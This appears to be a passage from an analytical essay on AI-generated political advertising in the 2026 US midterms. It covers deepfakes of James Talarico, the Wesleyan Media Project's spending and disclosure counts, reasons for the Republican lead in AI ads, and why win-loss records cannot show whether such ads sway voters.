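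The deepfakes did not save Paxton. They could still have taken a point or two from Talarico without changing the result, or won him some sympathy. Radcliffe credited Talarico's victory to Paxton's history of scandals, Talarico's appeal to churchgoers and moderate Republicans, and years of growth in the suburbs. Democrats also had a very good night. Ardary (2026), in *What James Talarico’s political shockwave means for Texas*, placed the result in a string of Democratic victories.

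The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* argues that the deepfakes might have failed because a false portrait of a candidate works only when voters never see the real one, and Talarico's social media team kept showing him answering ordinary questions at town halls. That is plausible, and it would mean that deepfakes are more dangerous to obscure candidates than to famous ones. But Talarico was also running in one of the most expensive Senate races in the country and had the money to be seen widely, which many candidates for lower offices do not.

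The Republican primary for the same seat shows how hard it can be to judge whether an AI ad succeeded. In January, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI video that depicted a rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog." The video had no disclosure, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Hunt did not reach the runoff, in which Cornyn lost the nomination to Paxton.

### How much campaigns spent on AI ads

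The midterm totals come mainly from the Wesleyan Media Project, which published three counts before the election. The May figures are from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the September figures from *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures from Rogelberg's article in Fortune.

| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
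|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Through October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |

After the election, Deck (2026) cited Tuquero's reporting for Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, and put the final spending total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Wesleyan had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, so the new total is probably a later version of the same count.

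These sums are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads on broadcast television, streaming television and the internet. They exclude the cost of making the ads, which may have been very low, and videos that people simply post. Curran's Batman video would have counted only if somebody had paid to promote it, so the figures leave out most of what made Pratt's campaign unusual.

The definition of an AI ad is also broad, covering both a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate and an ad that uses an AI-made handshake instead of stock footage. An ad's full cost counts even if AI supplied only a few seconds of it.

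Wesleyan's researchers found the ads by searching for disclaimers, following news reports, and having their own coders flag suspicious footage. They say every total is an undercount, since subtle uses of AI are easy to miss. Some of the growth in the table must also reflect a more thorough search, because the coders had just started work in May. But some of the growth is real, since 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared since the beginning of April.

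The same problem affects the disclosure figures. In May the researchers relied more on disclaimers and press coverage to find AI ads, so they were bound to find many labelled ones. As their coders caught more unlabelled ads, the unlabelled share would have risen even if campaigns' habits had stayed the same. Unlabelled ads are also harder to catch, so the true share without a disclaimer is probably above 70%.

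Many of those ads broke no law. Federal law does not require them to be labeled, and 28 states had passed laws on AI in political ads by late May, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). Most of those state laws only require disclosure. Oregon officials are investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood broke one of them with the many AI videos he used in a Republican congressional primary, which he lost. OPB (2026) called him the state's heaviest user of AI ads this year.

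Deck also reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, which is hard to reconcile with the October count. If 81% of 220 ads were Republican, about 42 were not. For Republicans to reach 90% of the total, the list would have had to grow to about 420 ads in about three weeks, with every new ad Republican. The 90% may instead be the Republican share of spending, which was 88% in October. Either way, Republicans paid for the great majority of the AI advertising identified.

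### Why Republicans used AI more

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, thinks campaigns hold back from new technology until they know how their own voters will react. Trump and other Republican leaders have supported the AI industry, so Republican candidates had less to fear from their base. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's use of AI imagery in everyday communication makes it look normal for everyone else in the party.

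*The Slop Doctrine* agrees about the alliance with technology companies but thinks the attraction is also aesthetic. The essay, from The Bulwark, a political site whose writers mostly oppose Trump, argues that image generators produce glossy, generic, conventionally attractive people, which suit a movement that is uncomfortable with difference. It compares the results to the paintings of Jon McNaughton, who was putting Trump in heroic scenes before AI made such pictures easy to make. The software can also produce, in seconds, an image of something that never happened, such as Haitian immigrants eating pets. The essay adds that supporters enjoy the pictures partly because they annoy liberals.

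Some of the essay's argument fits the Pratt videos very well, especially the point about simple battles between good and evil. It is weaker when it treats the "uniformly thin and shiny" women in the Pilates video as evidence of a conservative feminine ideal, since a Hollywood casting director might well have chosen the same women for a Los Angeles Pilates class. The essay also calls the video Pratt's campaign ad, though Sonoiki made it. The argument about idealized people explains little of the money spent in the midterms. The Washington Examiner found in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively in attack ads.

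One reader replied that the essay had missed how easy slop is to make and digest, which is a sensible point. The reader also said that the right's voters had been "spoon fed" simple answers for two generations. That is an insult with no evidence behind it, and it does not explain why Republican campaigns adopted the tools only recently.

Republican strategists told Reuters that AI video was persuasive, quick and cheap to make, and well suited to satire that people share. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), said the software let Republicans show their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Campaigns have long tied local candidates to unpopular national figures, and AI lets them fabricate footage of the two together.

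Democrats have used AI as well. Candidates of both parties did so in the Texas primaries, and Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the ads in Wesleyan's September count. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), 49% of Democratic consultants said they used AI daily in their work, a smaller share than among Republicans. Voters never see much of that work. Some Republican consultants, for example, test messages on simulated voters. The gap between the parties is much wider for ads that voters do see. By October, Democrats had begun presenting Republicans' AI ads as proof that Republicans did not care about the truth, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

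Republican candidates may not be able to use AI ads this freely for long. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63% of Republicans opposed building data centers in their area. If their dislike of the industry spreads to its products, Republican candidates will face the same risk that already worries Democrats.

### Why win-loss records mislead

Jackson (2026) reported on NPR in July that candidates who embraced AI had seen "mixed results". After the midterms, NPR published a harsher verdict in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Javaid reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology, though many of these strategists sell ads and so have an interest in more experiments. But election results alone can't support NPR's conclusion that the ads didn't sway voters.

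Suppose that AI ads have no effect, and that in 100 races between a Republican and a Democrat, only the Republican uses AI in 80 and only the Democrat does in 20. It is a bad year for Republicans, who win 40% of both groups of races. The AI users then win 32 races as Republicans and 12 as Democrats, for a total of 44, and their opponents win 56. AI ads would seem to hurt candidates, but the whole difference would come from party. In a good year for Republicans, the same ads would seem to help.

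Candidates' prospects distort the record in a similar way. Cuomo was behind when his AI ads appeared, and a candidate who is behind has less to lose from a gamble. Attack ads can distort the record in the opposite direction. According to Javaid, Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republican groups probably paid for deepfakes of the Texas Democrat because he had a chance of winning.

 

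It is also hard to decide which candidate's record should include an outside group's ad. Between September 8 and 27, sponsors spent over $112 million on ads in the Texas Senate race, and outside groups paid for 82.5% of it, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Paxton himself spent almost nothing, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with his party. Counting Texas as a defeat for a candidate who used AI therefore mostly reflects other people's decisions. In Kentucky, super PACs attacked both men, so the race counts as one win and one loss for AI ads, whatever effect they had.

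Attack ads and videos that celebrate a candidate also have different purposes. The Texas deepfakes were meant to put off people who might otherwise vote for Talarico, whereas Pratt's fans also made him the hero of their videos. The failure of one kind is weak evidence that the other will fail.

The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes a 2025 school board election near Columbus, Ohio, in which three Republican-endorsed men posted AI clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The men lost. Voters may have found the clips offensive or simply preferred the women.

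A fairer comparison would match candidates of the same party in similar districts, then check whether those with AI ads did better than past elections would predict. If results typically differ from the prediction by five points for reasons unrelated to AI, measuring the ads' average effect to within one point would take about 200 races with AI ads and 200 without. Experiments suggest that a typical political ad has an effect of only about one point. A party committee could learn more by randomly assigning AI and filmed versions of an ad to different television markets.
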